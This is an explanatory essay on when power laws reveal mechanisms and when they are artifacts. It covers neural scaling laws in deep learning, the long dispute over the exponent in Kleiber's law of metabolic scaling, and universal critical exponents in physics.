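# When power laws in deep learning reveal mechanisms and when they are artifacts

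## What a power law is, and what would show its cause

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^b. Multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by the same amount, whatever the starting value of x. Power laws appear in physics, biology and economics, and over the past decade they have become a working tool in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks on data. The prediction error of these networks falls along a smooth power law as developers add parameters, data and computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes how developers use these curves for planning. They train some small models, fit a curve, and use it to decide how to spend the budget for a large one. Why the error follows a power law is still an open question. Experience in other sciences suggests caution, because a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes can come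 from a definite process or merely from how someone handled the data.

The number b is the exponent. For example, if y = 12·x^(−0.5), y halves whenever x grows fourfold, whether x goes from 1 to 4 or from one million to four million. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log 12 − 0.5·log x, a straight line in log x and log y. So on a log-log plot, where equal steps along an axis multiply the value by the same factor, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

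In an exponential, by contrast, *adding* a fixed amount to x multiplies y by a fixed factor. For example, y = 12·2^(−(x−1)/3) halves every time x rises by 3.

| x | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 64 | 1.5 | 0.000006 |

The columns start together and end a factor of about 260,000 apart. A falling power law keeps falling as x grows, but more and more slowly. With a small exponent it falls slowly from the start, so at b = −0.05, halving y takes a millionfold increase in x. As Zhao notes, many language-model experiments give small exponents, so huge increases in computation produce modest reductions in error.

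A power law can be either a relation between two quantities or a distribution, which describes how often one quantity takes each value. Johnston's *Pondering the power law* gives an example of each. The inverse-square law of gravity relates a force to a distance, and the Gutenberg–Richter law describes how many earthquakes of each magnitude a place experiences. Word frequencies are another example of a distribution. A few words like "the" make up much of any long text, most of its vocabulary occurs only once or twice, and the number of words that occur x times falls off roughly as a power of x.

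*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) defines a power-law distribution as p(x) ∝ x^(−α), with α usually between 2 and 3. In practice, it tends to hold only above some minimum x. The average is a poor summary of such data. Hardly any adult is twice the average height, but the average American city, town or village had 8,226 people in the 2000 census, and a large share of the population lived in places many times bigger.

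The power law for loss against model size is a relation between two quantities, like the law of gravity, which relates force to distance. Statistical tools built for distributions do not automatically apply to it. A power law in word frequencies also does not by itself explain a power law in loss, though researchers have proposed several theories to derive the loss curve from the statistics of the text.

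### Loss, compute and the two stages of training

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text that it did not see in training, and lower is better. Researchers also call this average cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats perplexity and cross-entropy as one measure and describes pretraining as training a compressor, since a good predictor of text can also compress it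 well.

No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "her name was", many continuations are fair. The standard formula therefore has a floor. In the version that Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give for model size, it is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α + L_∞

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), N_c and α are constants that researchers fit to the data, and L_∞ is the irreducible loss, the floor that remains however large the model grows. Only the part above the floor follows a power law, with exponent −α. A similar formula holds for the amount of data, and the Chinchilla formula puts a model-size term and a data term over a single floor. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal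 Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, estimate it, as is usual, at six operations per parameter per token of training data.

All of this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes how the model uses what it learned. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage, which is where models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models can therefore have the same pretraining loss but very different capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores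 of 127 and 149.

### One recipe, or a string of releases

Strictly speaking, a scaling law applies to one training recipe. Researchers fix the network's architecture, the data mix, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the loss measure, then train a series of models that differ only in scale. Zhao calls this a "controlled experimental family" and warns that the fitted curve is useful only while the recipe stays comparable.

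A time trend plots loss or capability against release date. It differs from a power law, although the two plots can look much the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots this trend for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The models differ in compute, data and method, so the slope combines the effects of all three.

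A trend in loss over time combines the effects of the scaling exponent and the growth in compute. Suppose the loss above the floor is A·C^(−α), where C is compute, and a developer multiplies its compute by g every year. After t years the excess loss has shrunk by the factor g^(−αt), so the power law in compute has become an exponential in time, with a yearly rate that depends on both g and α. A developer with α = 0.05 that grows its compute sixteenfold a year will see its excess loss fall by about 13% a year, and so will one with α = 0.1 that grows it fourfold. The trend over time therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Better methods that lower A a little each year would also steepen the trend.

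The 2026 bend in OpenAI's curve therefore has more than one possible explanation. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposed in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of compute. On that account, ordinary progress that arrived late is enough to explain the bend.

### Mechanism and artifact

A mechanism is the process that produces a curve, described well enough to predict how the curve would change under different conditions. An artifact is a feature of the curve that comes instead from the fitting, the averaging, the choice of metric or the selection of data.

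Fitting can give the wrong exponent even when the power law is real. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 numbers from a distribution with a known exponent of 2.5, then fitted a least-squares line to a log-log histogram, as scientists had done since the nineteenth century. The line gave an exponent between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on how they binned the data. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, gave 2.5.

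Loss curves are also hard to fit because they level off toward an unknown floor. Suppose the true curve is 12·x^(−0.5) plus a floor of 1. At x = 1, 4, 16 and 64, the loss is 13, 7, 4 and 2.5. If an analyst ignores the floor, the line on the log-log plot flattens, with its steepness falling from 0.45 to 0.34. Subtracting a floor of 2 makes the line steepen from 0.57 to 1. Only subtracting the correct floor gives a straight line, and in practice analysts have to estimate the floor from the same few points as the exponent. Lavie and colleagues warn that the power-law form itself may be an artifact of fits with too little freedom.

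An average can have a shape that no individual case has. If a different one of ten pupils grasps long division each day for ten days, each pupil's record shows a sudden step, but the class average climbs steadily. Loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, so its smoothness is little evidence of how a network learns any one skill. Averaging exponentials with different rates can even produce a power law.

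The metric is the quantity on the vertical axis. Zhao points out that loss can fall smoothly while a pass-or-fail score for the same models changes abruptly, a difference that is central to the dispute over emergent abilities. The choice of metric can also affect trends over time. The research group Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI capabilities on four metrics. One of them, built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. The group suggested that this may be because the benchmark allows five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

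The choice of which points to plot also affects the trend. A frontier trend, such as Epoch AI's for its capabilities index, runs through the models that set records, and a line through record holders cannot go down. Analysts of distributions make a similar but less obvious choice when they set the minimum value above which to fit. A high minimum discards most of the data, and with few points left, almost any curve will look like a power law.

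### Four tests of a power law

One test is whether the power law fits better than the alternatives over a wide range. Between x = 1 and x = 4, the power law and the exponential in the table above differ by at most about 12%, so moderate noise would make them indistinguishable. At x = 16 they differ eightfold. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 points from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight on log-log axes. To tell such distributions apart, they simulate many data sets from the best-fitting power law and reject it if the real data lie much further from the fit than the simulated data do. They then check whether another distribution makes the data more probable. Some of the 24 real data sets they examined, all conjectured to follow power laws, failed.

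A common rule of thumb is that a power law should give a straight line over at least a factor of 100 on both axes. Loss curves can cover that range in compute but are unlikely to cover it in loss. With an exponent of −0.05, reducing excess loss by a factor of 100 would take 10^40 times the compute. As a practical substitute, Zhao recommends fitting the curve to smaller runs and checking it against a larger run left out of the fit.

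A stricter test is data collapse. If a theory correctly describes how scale affects the systems it covers, rescaling the axes according to the theory should make the curves from many systems fall onto one. *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling* traces the idea to the physicist Rushbrooke, who saw it in the coexistence curves of many simple systems, and proposes a numerical score for the quality of a collapse to replace judgment by eye.

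Qiu and colleagues tried this on neural networks. They trained models of about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict images or chess moves, giving each the amount of data that makes best use of its compute. They subtracted the estimated floor from each loss curve, divided the result by its final value, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for different model sizes nearly coincided. When the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) shrank towards zero during training, the curves lay closer together than repeated runs of a single model usually do. As expected, this collapse failed when the estimated floor was badly wrong or when the amount of data grew too fast with model size.

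Their explanation is short. Suppose loss is L_0 + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), with t the number of training tokens and p the number of parameters. The best use of compute requires μ·t^(−μ) = ν·p^(−ν), so the two terms keep a constant ratio r = ν/μ at the end of training. At a fraction x of the way through, the rescaled loss is then

(r·x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

and p has dropped out. This is a real result about the form of the curve. But the derivation starts from the two power laws and would go through whatever had caused them, so the collapse is evidence that the formula is right and leaves the origin of μ and ν untouched.

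To find the cause of a power law, one has to change a possible cause and measure the effect. If the exponent comes from the data, then altering the data should change it by a calculable amount, and swapping the optimizer should not. A common suggestion is that loss follows a power law because the data already contain power laws. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports an experiment that trained networks on random walks over artificial graphs without power laws. The loss still followed a power law, so power laws in the data are not necessary for this result, though they could still be the cause in natural language.

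The hardest test for a proposed mechanism is to predict the exponent before anyone measures it. Deriving the exponent afterward is much weaker evidence, because a theorist who knows the value can adjust the assumptions until the derivation produces it. This has been a complaint in the long argument over Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's metabolic rate to its body mass. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that no framework can yet reliably predict deep learning exponents in advance across realistic settings, though they see recent progress.

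### Forecasting without knowing the cause

A curve can still be useful when its cause is unknown. Simon and colleagues point out that Kepler, Boyle and Hooke found their laws as regularities, well before anyone could explain them. Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the pull on it, let engineers design springs without knowing about atoms. It works because the underlying process stays the same from one gentle pull to the next. A scaling law predicts the next model's performance for the same reason, provided the developer keeps the same training recipe.

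The atomic explanation of Hooke's law lets us predict where the law fails. A spring returns to its shape after a small force because its atoms keep their arrangement, but a large enough force changes that arrangement, and the extension is then no longer proportional to the force. Measurements using only small forces could not have located that point, however many were made. Our understanding of loss curves is currently closer to Hooke's understanding of springs than to a modern materials scientist's. If the curves' exponents come from the data, we would expect the fitted law to become unreliable when developers run short of fresh text or switch to a different kind. If the exponents come partly from the optimizer, a new optimizer could change the curve even when the data stay the same.

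The gap matters most for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack, because those forecasts must hold for models that nobody has built yet. Pachocki has proposed that developers set limits on measures such as pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Such a limit works only as well as loss predicts capability, and that relationship may fail just past the range where anyone has checked it.

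## Metabolic rate and body mass: a long dispute over one exponent

Biologists have argued since the nineteenth century about how an animal's use of energy depends on its size. They compare basal metabolic rate, the energy a resting, fasting adult uses when it is neither too hot nor too cold, and they usually estimate it from the oxygen the animal consumes. Large species use more energy in total than small ones but less per gram. On a log-log plot of metabolic rate against body mass, mammals lie close to a straight line, and most of the dispute has been over whether its slope is 2/3 or 3/4. Biologists have linked the 2/3 slope to the loss of heat through the skin and the 3/4 slope to the transport of blood.

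### From the surface law to Kleiber's law

The surface argument goes back to Sarrus and Rameaux in the 1830s. An animal that keeps a steady temperature has to lose heat through its surface as fast as it makes it. *A Gentle Introduction to Scaling Laws in Biological Systems* (Ribeiro and Pereira, 2021) compares a mouse with an elephant a million times heavier, treating both as spheres. The elephant's radius is 100 times the mouse's and its surface area 10,000 times. If heat production grew in proportion to mass, each patch of elephant skin would have to shed 100 times as much heat as a mouse patch of the same size. Surface area grows as the square of length and mass as the cube, so heat production proportional to surface area grows as M^(2/3). Max Rubner's measurements on dogs in 1883 fitted this exponent, and by 1901 the physiologist Voit was claiming that many species release about 50 watts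 per square meter.

Max Kleiber broke with the surface law in 1932, as Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues recount in *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (2026). Kleiber, who worked in animal husbandry in California, fitted 13 data points, from a dove to a steer, and got an exponent of 0.74. Brody and Procter published a larger set the same year and got 0.734 for mammals but 0.64 for birds. Kleiber later settled on 3/4 for everything, partly because M^(3/4) is easy to work out on a slide rule.

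The convenient rounding to 3/4 then came to be treated as a law. Dodds, Rothman and Weitz (2001), in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, went back to the early papers and found that 32 of the 67 mammals in Brody's influential 1945 list had artificial values, most of which Brody had calculated from earlier formulas. They also found that Hemmingsen, whose 1960 paper extended the law to single-celled organisms, drew a line with slope 0.73 for his mammal data instead of fitting one, because Kleiber and Brody had already established that slope.

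### How far apart 2/3 and 3/4 are

The ratio of M^(3/4) to M^(2/3) is M^(1/12). Mass grows by five orders of magnitude from a 10-gram mouse to a one-tonne bull, so the ratio between the two laws changes by a factor of 10^(5/12), or about 2.6. If the lines cross in the middle of that range, they differ by a factor of only about 1.6 at each end. Species of the same mass can differ by more than that, so nobody could settle the exponent by looking at a plot of the data. In *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008) gave their simulated mammals a tenfold scatter in metabolic rate at a given mass to mimic real ones.

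The estimated exponent depends on which animals researchers include and how they treat the measurements. This is a harder problem than scatter, which alone would not have kept the dispute going for so long, because random error shrinks as the sample grows. For 391 mammals, Dodds and colleagues report a standard error of 0.008 on the exponent, about a tenth of the gap between 2/3 and 3/4.

### The branching network of West, Brown and Enquist

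For decades the exponent 3/4 had no widely accepted explanation. In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived it from the shape of the blood vessels. They assumed that every vessel splits into n smaller ones, from the aorta at level 0 down to the capillaries at level N, which gives N_cap = n^N capillaries.

1. Capillaries are the same size in every species, and each delivers oxygen at the same rate. Metabolic rate B is therefore proportional to N_cap.
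2. The network fills the body. A vessel of length l serves a region of volume roughly l³, and the regions at each level have to add up to the whole animal. Since n vessels take over the region of one, length shrinks by a factor of n^(−1/3) at each branching.
3. Evolution has minimized the energy spent on pumping. The heartbeat travels as a wave, and part of it reflects wastefully at a branching unless the daughter vessels together have the same cross-section as their parent. So the radius shrinks by n^(−1/2).
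4. The blood in one level is the number of vessels times cross-section times length. Number times cross-section stays constant, so only the length matters, and each level holds n^(1/3) times as much blood as the next one down. Over N levels that factor compounds to n^(N/3), which is N_cap^(1/3). The levels nearest the heart dominate the sum, and total blood volume is proportional to N_cap × N_cap^(1/3) = N_cap^(4/3).
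5. Blood volume is proportional to body mass, which measurements on mammals support. Hence M ∝ B^(4/3), and B ∝ M^(3/4).

For example, an animal with eight times as many capillaries as another needs 16 times as much blood to fill its longer vessels, and so weighs 16 times as much.

The published mathematics was weaker than this outline suggests. Dodds and colleagues found that the energy minimization for pulsing blood, carried out as described, gives vessel walls a negative thickness, and that reasonable repairs give an exponent of 6/7. Assuming a space-filling network that preserves cross-section still gives 3/4, but that derivation does not use the principle of least energy. Savage and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the model, also reject its claim that least energy forces the branching ratio n to be the same at every level.

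### Other routes to 3/4

Banavar, Maritan and Rinaldo derived the same exponent in 1999 without assuming fractal branching. They modeled the body as identical sites that consume blood, supplied from a central source by the most direct network possible. A site k steps from the source needs k units of blood in transit. In three dimensions the number of sites at distance k grows as k², so a body that extends κ steps has about κ³ sites, while the blood in transit grows as κ × κ³ = κ⁴. Consumption therefore grows as blood volume to the power 3/4. In D dimensions the exponent is D/(D+1), and they applied the two-dimensional version to river networks.

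This derivation also has a weakness, which Dodds and colleagues point out. If the sites are all the same size, their number should be proportional to the body's volume, and so to its mass, which contradicts the result. Ilker and colleagues resolve the contradiction, but their solution requires larger animals to have fewer sites per unit volume and the flow speed in each link to be proportional to the link's length.

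An older theory derives the 3/4 exponent without considering blood circulation. In 1973 Thomas McMahon treated limbs as rods that must not buckle under their own weight. This requires length to grow as radius^(2/3), so mass M, which is proportional to radius² × length, grows as radius^(8/3). The cross-section of muscle, and with it muscle power, then grows as M^(3/4). The theory lost favor mainly because muscle power has little to do with the metabolism of an animal at rest.

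Heat loss can also produce an exponent of 3/4. The surface law assumes that all animals are equally well insulated and tolerate the same gap between skin and air temperature, but Ilker and colleagues note that larger mammals at rest tolerate a wider gap, which grows roughly as M^0.2. If heat loss per unit of surface, for each degree of that gap, fell as M^(−0.12), the total exponent would be 2/3 + 0.2 − 0.12, or about 0.75. Nobody has measured this decline well enough to say whether −0.12 is right. Still, an exponent of 3/4 evidently would not rule out the surface mechanism or establish the network mechanism.

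### What the mammals and birds show

In the data that Dodds and colleagues reanalyzed, the exponent for mammals depends on the range of masses:

| Mammals included | Species | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 kg | 276 | 0.662 |
| Up to 10 kg | 357 | 0.668 |
| Up to 100 kg | 381 | 0.698 |
| All | 391 | 0.710 |
| 10 kg and over only | 34 | 0.877 |

For mammals up to 10 kg, the data are compatible with an exponent of 2/3 and firmly reject 3/4. A standard test of the slope over all 391 mammal species rejects both values. For the 398 bird species the exponent is 0.664, very close to the surface law's 2/3. The exponent rises with size in Kleiber's own data too, from 0.667 for his five species under 10 kg to 0.754 for the eight above.

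White and Seymour (2003), in *Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass(2/3)*, based their exponent of 2/3 on 619 species from 19 orders, spanning five orders of magnitude in body mass. Savage et al. (2004) responded by compiling data on 626 mammals and defending an exponent of 3/4. The review *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* reports that three further papers then argued that neither value was right, and it calls the search for one exponent futile. Sieg et al. (2009) noted that large reanalyses of metabolic data were multiplying while publication of new measurements on mammals had dropped below the level of 1960.

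Body temperature is one reason such similar collections of mammals could support different exponents. Larger mammals tend to run slightly warmer, and a warmer body burns energy faster, by roughly 9% per degree at typical sensitivities. This slightly raises the exponent. A later paper by White and Seymour, *Allometric scaling of mammalian metabolism*, gives an exponent of 0.686 for true basal rates, 0.675 after adjusting every species to 36.2 °C, and 0.712 for a looser class of resting measurements. The conditions of measurement therefore changed the exponent more than the temperature correction did. Digestion is a particular problem because cattle and other large grazers keep fermenting food long after a meal, which makes them hard to measure in a properly fasting state.

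Related species resemble each other, so the 179 rodents among the 391 mammals are not independent data points. White and Seymour's 2003 analysis dealt with this by averaging within each order before fitting. Grouping can also change the slope. Lasiewski and Dawson found an exponent of 0.724 for perching birds and 0.723 for other birds, but 0.668 for all birds together. Perching birds tend to be small and to burn more energy for their size, so combining the two groups raises the left end of the fitted line and makes it shallower. A defender of 3/4 can call the pooled exponent an artifact, but a critic can reply that with enough freedom to subdivide, one can find almost any slope. Heusner split mammals into groups of close relatives, each with its own line of slope 2/3, but species within such a group differ in mass by less than a factor of ten, which is too narrow a range to establish a power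 law.

The choice of species also determines how much large animals influence the fit. More than 90% of the mammals in the table weigh 10 kg or less, so a fit that counts each species once mostly reflects small mammals. Weighting each mass range equally would raise the exponent toward 3/4.

The physiologist Gary Packard has objected to fitting lines to logarithms. Such a fit minimizes proportional errors, so missing a shrew's metabolic rate by 10% counts as much as missing an elephant's by 10%. On an ordinary scale, the elephant's 10% would far exceed the shrew's entire metabolism, and the largest animals would almost entirely determine the curve. Packard argues that a line that looks good in logarithms can describe those animals badly, and recommends fitting curves to the untransformed measurements. Which method is better depends on the scatter. *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue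 studies* explains that the logarithmic fit is the maximum-likelihood one if the scatter is proportional to metabolic rate and roughly bell-shaped in logarithms. Dodds and colleagues checked this for birds and for mammals up to 10 kg and found the scatter broadly consistent with that shape, so the usual method seems defensible at least for those animals.

### Finite size and the wrong curvature

The rising exponents in the table suggest that the relationship between metabolic rate and mass is a curve on log-log axes, not a straight line. Kolokotrones and colleagues argued in 2010 that this is true for mammals, with the slope increasing with mass. A single exponent is then an average over whichever masses the researcher included, and both 2/3 and 3/4 can fairly describe part of the range.

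Defenders of the network model had a reply ready, since West, Brown and Enquist had said from the start that small mammals should deviate from 3/4. The rule in step 3 holds only for large vessels. In small ones, friction wastes more energy than reflected waves do, and the least wasteful arrangement lets the total cross-section grow at each branching, which also slows the blood so that oxygen can leave it. Each of these levels then holds the same volume of blood as the next. Adding the two kinds of level gives

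M = c₁·B^(4/3) + c₂·B

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. In a very large animal the first term dominates and the slope is 3/4. In a smaller one the second term matters more, and the slope moves toward 1.

Savage and colleagues worked out in 2008 how much this matters for real mammals. By the model's estimates, the last 24 levels before the capillaries are small vessels, while a shrew has about 25 levels in all and a human about 34. Even in humans, then, most levels are far from the ideal that gives 3/4. Artificial mammals built to these specifications, spanning eight orders of magnitude in mass, had a fitted exponent of 0.81. This refuted the common criticism that the model could produce only 3/4. But 0.81 lies outside the 95% confidence intervals of the published exponents for mammals. The corrected model also has the wrong curvature, since its slope falls with mass, whereas the slope for the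 626 mammals in the 2004 compilation tends to rise.

The same paper reports attempts to repair the model. A gradual transition between large and small vessels raised the exponent further. Letting the small vessels branch into three, four or five lowered it, but never to 3/4. A network made only of large-vessel branchings gave an exponent of about 0.74 and a curve that bent in the right direction, but blood would then flow as fast through the capillaries as through the aorta, and such a network also contradicts measurements of small vessels. The paper concludes that, if the data are right, at least one of the model's assumptions must be dropped, while keeping the broader idea that supply networks shape metabolism. That seems reasonable as a research program, but the broader idea predicts no particular exponent, so it is much harder to refute than the 1997 model.

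Several other accounts also say how the slope should change with size:

| Account | Slope as mammals get larger |
|---|---|
| Surface law | Stays at 2/3 |
| Network model, ideal form | Stays at 3/4 |
| Network model, finite size | Falls toward 3/4 |
| Energy reserves | Falls from 1 toward 3/4 |
| Surface term plus mass term | Rises from 2/3 toward 1 |
| Measurements | Tends to rise, from about 2/3 |

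The energy-reserve account, dynamic energy budget theory, divides the body into working tissue and fuel stores, and assumes that tissue draws on the stores through their surfaces. It gives the same equation as the finite network, with different constants, so plotting metabolic rate against mass cannot distinguish the two. Neither account matches the observed curvature.

*On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* gives the mixed account, which adds a term proportional to M to one proportional to M^(2/3). Where the mass term supplies a quarter of the total, the local slope is 3/4, although neither term has that exponent. This account's curve bends in the same direction as the data, but its physical explanation is weaker. It treats metabolic rate as energy intake, divided between useful work and heat, but as Ilker and colleagues object, physiologists measure the total heat the animal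 gives off.

*The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law and the Generalized Metabolic Scaling Theorem* (Marchesi, 2026) derives the exponent dα/(2d+α) from a new version of the network theory. Here d is the number of dimensions, and α is the power for which the sum of the vessel radii, each raised to α, stays constant at a branching. With d = 3, the exponent is 3/4 under the rule for pulse waves (α = 2) and 1 under the rule for friction (α = 3). Marchesi argues that wave physics keeps the exponent at 3/4, that no network optimized for steady viscous flow can reproduce it, and that the original derivation fails on its own assumptions. He also predicts a steeper slope of about 0.9 in small mammals and invertebrates. For mammals, this is hard to reconcile with the figures of Dodds and colleagues, in which the small species have the shallower slope.

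### Hearts, capillaries and growth curves

The network model made many predictions besides the main exponent, and a good number look impressive. Ribeiro and Pereira list predicted and measured exponents: 0.375 and 0.36 for the radius of the aorta, 0.375 and 0.39 for the diameter of the windpipe, −0.25 and −0.25 for heart rate, and 0.25 and 0.25 for the time blood takes to go around the body.

These successes are not all independent. Circulation time is blood volume divided by the heart's output, so if blood volume grows as M and output as M^(3/4), circulation time has to grow as M^(1/4). Any rival theory with the same exponent would also predict this. The sizes of the aorta and the windpipe are better evidence, because they depend on the geometry of the network. Heart rate fits the corrected model less well. Savage and colleagues found a slope of −0.33 over the smallest three orders of magnitude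 in mass and −0.25 over six, whereas in the model the slope is nearly constant at −0.27.

The number of capillaries would be the most direct test, but Ribeiro and Pereira's list gives no measured value for it. Dodds and colleagues cite counts in several regions of muscle that suggest exponents between 0.75 and 1. They add that a resting animal does not use all its capillaries at once, so their number may limit its maximum metabolic rate rather than its basal rate.

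The collapse of growth curves onto a single curve supports an exponent below 1 but does little to determine its value. West, Brown and Enquist derived a growth equation from the 3/4 exponent, and when they used it to rescale mass and age, animals of very different sizes followed the same curve. Ilker and colleagues repeated the rescaling with exponents of 0.55 and 0.95, and the curves collapsed about as well.

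### Beyond mammals

If supply networks cause the scaling, organisms without them should scale differently. DeLong and colleagues reported in 2010 that metabolic rate rises faster than mass in bacteria and other prokaryotes, in proportion to mass in protists (single-celled organisms with a nucleus), and more slowly than mass in animals. Using a newer data set, Ilker and colleagues estimate exponents of 1.11 for prokaryotes and 0.86 for single-celled organisms with a nucleus, against 0.73 for mammals and 0.66 for birds. However, the fits for the two single-celled groups explain only 3% and 15% of the variation in metabolic rate per gram, so their differences from 1 may not be meaningful. From bacteria to whales, metabolic rate is roughly proportional to mass over 22 orders of magnitude, even though it rises more slowly than mass within most groups.

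Clarke (2025), in *The contribution of metabolic theory to ecology*, sees partial support for the network idea in this pattern. Slopes below 1 appear in animals with any kind of circulatory system, even one much simpler than the model's high-pressure system, though the exponent varies among groups.

Later theorists have mostly stopped trying to derive 3/4 as a universal constant. Douglas Glazier treats 2/3 and 1 as boundaries, the first set by surfaces and the second by tissue volume, and an animal's position between them depends on its way of life. *Divergent evolution of colony‐level metabolic scaling in ants* (2025) reports that observed exponents mostly fall between 0.5 and 1 but describes the causes as uncertain. Craig White, Dustin Marshall and colleagues proposed in 2022 that natural selection tunes the exponent. In their model, an animal puts all its spare energy into growth until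 it matures, then diverts a rising share to reproduction, and it may die at any moment. The exponent that yielded the most reproduction over an average lifetime was near 3/4. This result depends on the ranges assumed for the rates of growth, reproduction and death, and critics have questioned both those ranges and the fit of the growth model to chickens and fish.

The best-understood case of the 3/4 exponent comes from planarians, flatworms with no blood vessels. They grow when fed and shrink when starved, so an experimenter can vary their size without comparing species. Thommen and colleagues found in 2019 that planarian metabolic rate follows the 3/4 law closely, and they traced this to stored fuel. The metabolic rate per cell hardly changes with size, but cells in the largest worms hold 88 times as much fat and 8 times as much glycogen as cells in the smallest. Mass per cell therefore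 grows roughly as M^(1/4), so the number of cells, and with it the total metabolic rate, grows roughly as M^(3/4). West, Brown and Enquist had derived the same exponent from arteries, and measurements inside the cells were needed to show that it has a different cause in these worms.

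## Critical points in physics: different materials, the same exponents

Flatworms and the blood-vessel theory seem to share the exponent 3/4 by coincidence. Very different materials also share exponents at the critical points studied in physics, but in this case theorists can explain why.

### Magnets, fluids and the Ising model

As a bar of iron gets hotter, its magnetization shrinks, slowly at first and then faster, and reaches zero at about 770 °C without a jump. This is a continuous phase transition. When water boils in an open pan, by contrast, its density drops abruptly, by a factor of more than a thousand. At higher pressure the difference in density between liquid and vapor is smaller, and it vanishes at 374 °C and about 218 times atmospheric pressure. This is water's critical point, where the transition is also continuous.

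Let t = |1 − T/T_c| be the fractional distance from the critical temperature T_c. Near T_c, many quantities follow power laws in t, with exponents called critical exponents. The magnetization of iron and the density difference between liquid and vapor both shrink as t^β, though β differs between the two. The specific heat, the heat needed to warm a sample by one degree, has a part that varies as t^(−α). The correlation length, the distance over which fluctuations are linked, is usually a few atoms but grows as t^(−ν) near T_c. Close to the critical point, a fluid has dense and thin patches of every size up to the correlation length, and at the critical point there is no limit to their size.

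Johannes van der Waals explained the critical point of fluids in 1873 by assuming that only the average attraction of the other molecules acts on each molecule. Physics Today's *Critical point universality and fluids* recounts that Pierre Weiss modeled his 1907 theory of magnets on van der Waals's equation. Both theories incorrectly predict β = 1/2. Jules Verschaffelt had noticed by 1900 that measurements of fluids disagreed with this value.

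The Ising model, from the 1920s, includes the fluctuations that averaging leaves out. It is a grid of spins that point either up or down, and each spin tends to line up with its nearest neighbors. If an up spin represents a cell containing a molecule and a down spin represents an empty cell, the same grid is a crude model of a fluid. In three dimensions, calculations give the exponents β ≈ 0.326 and α ≈ 0.11.

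The exponents measured in real fluids are close to these values. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists measurements of 0.1075 ± 0.0054, 0.1084 ± 0.0023 and 0.111 ± 0.001 for α, and of 0.324 ± 0.002 and 0.341 ± 0.002 for β. Mixtures of two liquids, and magnets whose spins can point only along one axis, have similar exponents.

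The agreement isn't perfect. The higher measured value of β differs from the Ising model's by about seven times its quoted error. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* mentions two values of α for the magnet manganese difluoride, one 2.4 standard deviations above the theoretical value and the other 3.5 below. Errors in opposite directions for one substance suggest that experimenters underestimated their uncertainty. *Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) defends the minority view that fluids have their own, slightly different exponents. Still, the measured values of β differ from one another by about 0.02, while the Ising and van der Waals predictions differ by 0.17. The gap between predictions is larger relative to the spread in measurements than it was for biologists arguing over 2/3 and 3/4.

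### Superfluid helium in orbit

Gravity limits these measurements because it compresses the bottom of a sample more than the top. Lipa, Nissen and colleagues report in *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity* that, in xenon only a millimeter deep, this distorts the results once t falls below about 10^(−4). They instead used liquid helium, which becomes a superfluid, able to flow without friction, at about 2.2 degrees above absolute zero. Gravity still smears this transition over 1.3 millionths of a degree for each centimeter of depth. A thinner sample would reduce the smearing, but reducing it to a billionth of a degree would take a layer of about a hundredth of a millimeter. The correlation length grows so large near the transition that such a layer would no longer behave like bulk helium.

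So in 1992 the team flew a 3.5-centimeter sample on the space shuttle Columbia and measured its specific heat to within two billionths of a degree of the transition. They found α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003. Two recent predictions at the time, −0.0113 and −0.0146, lay on either side of this value.

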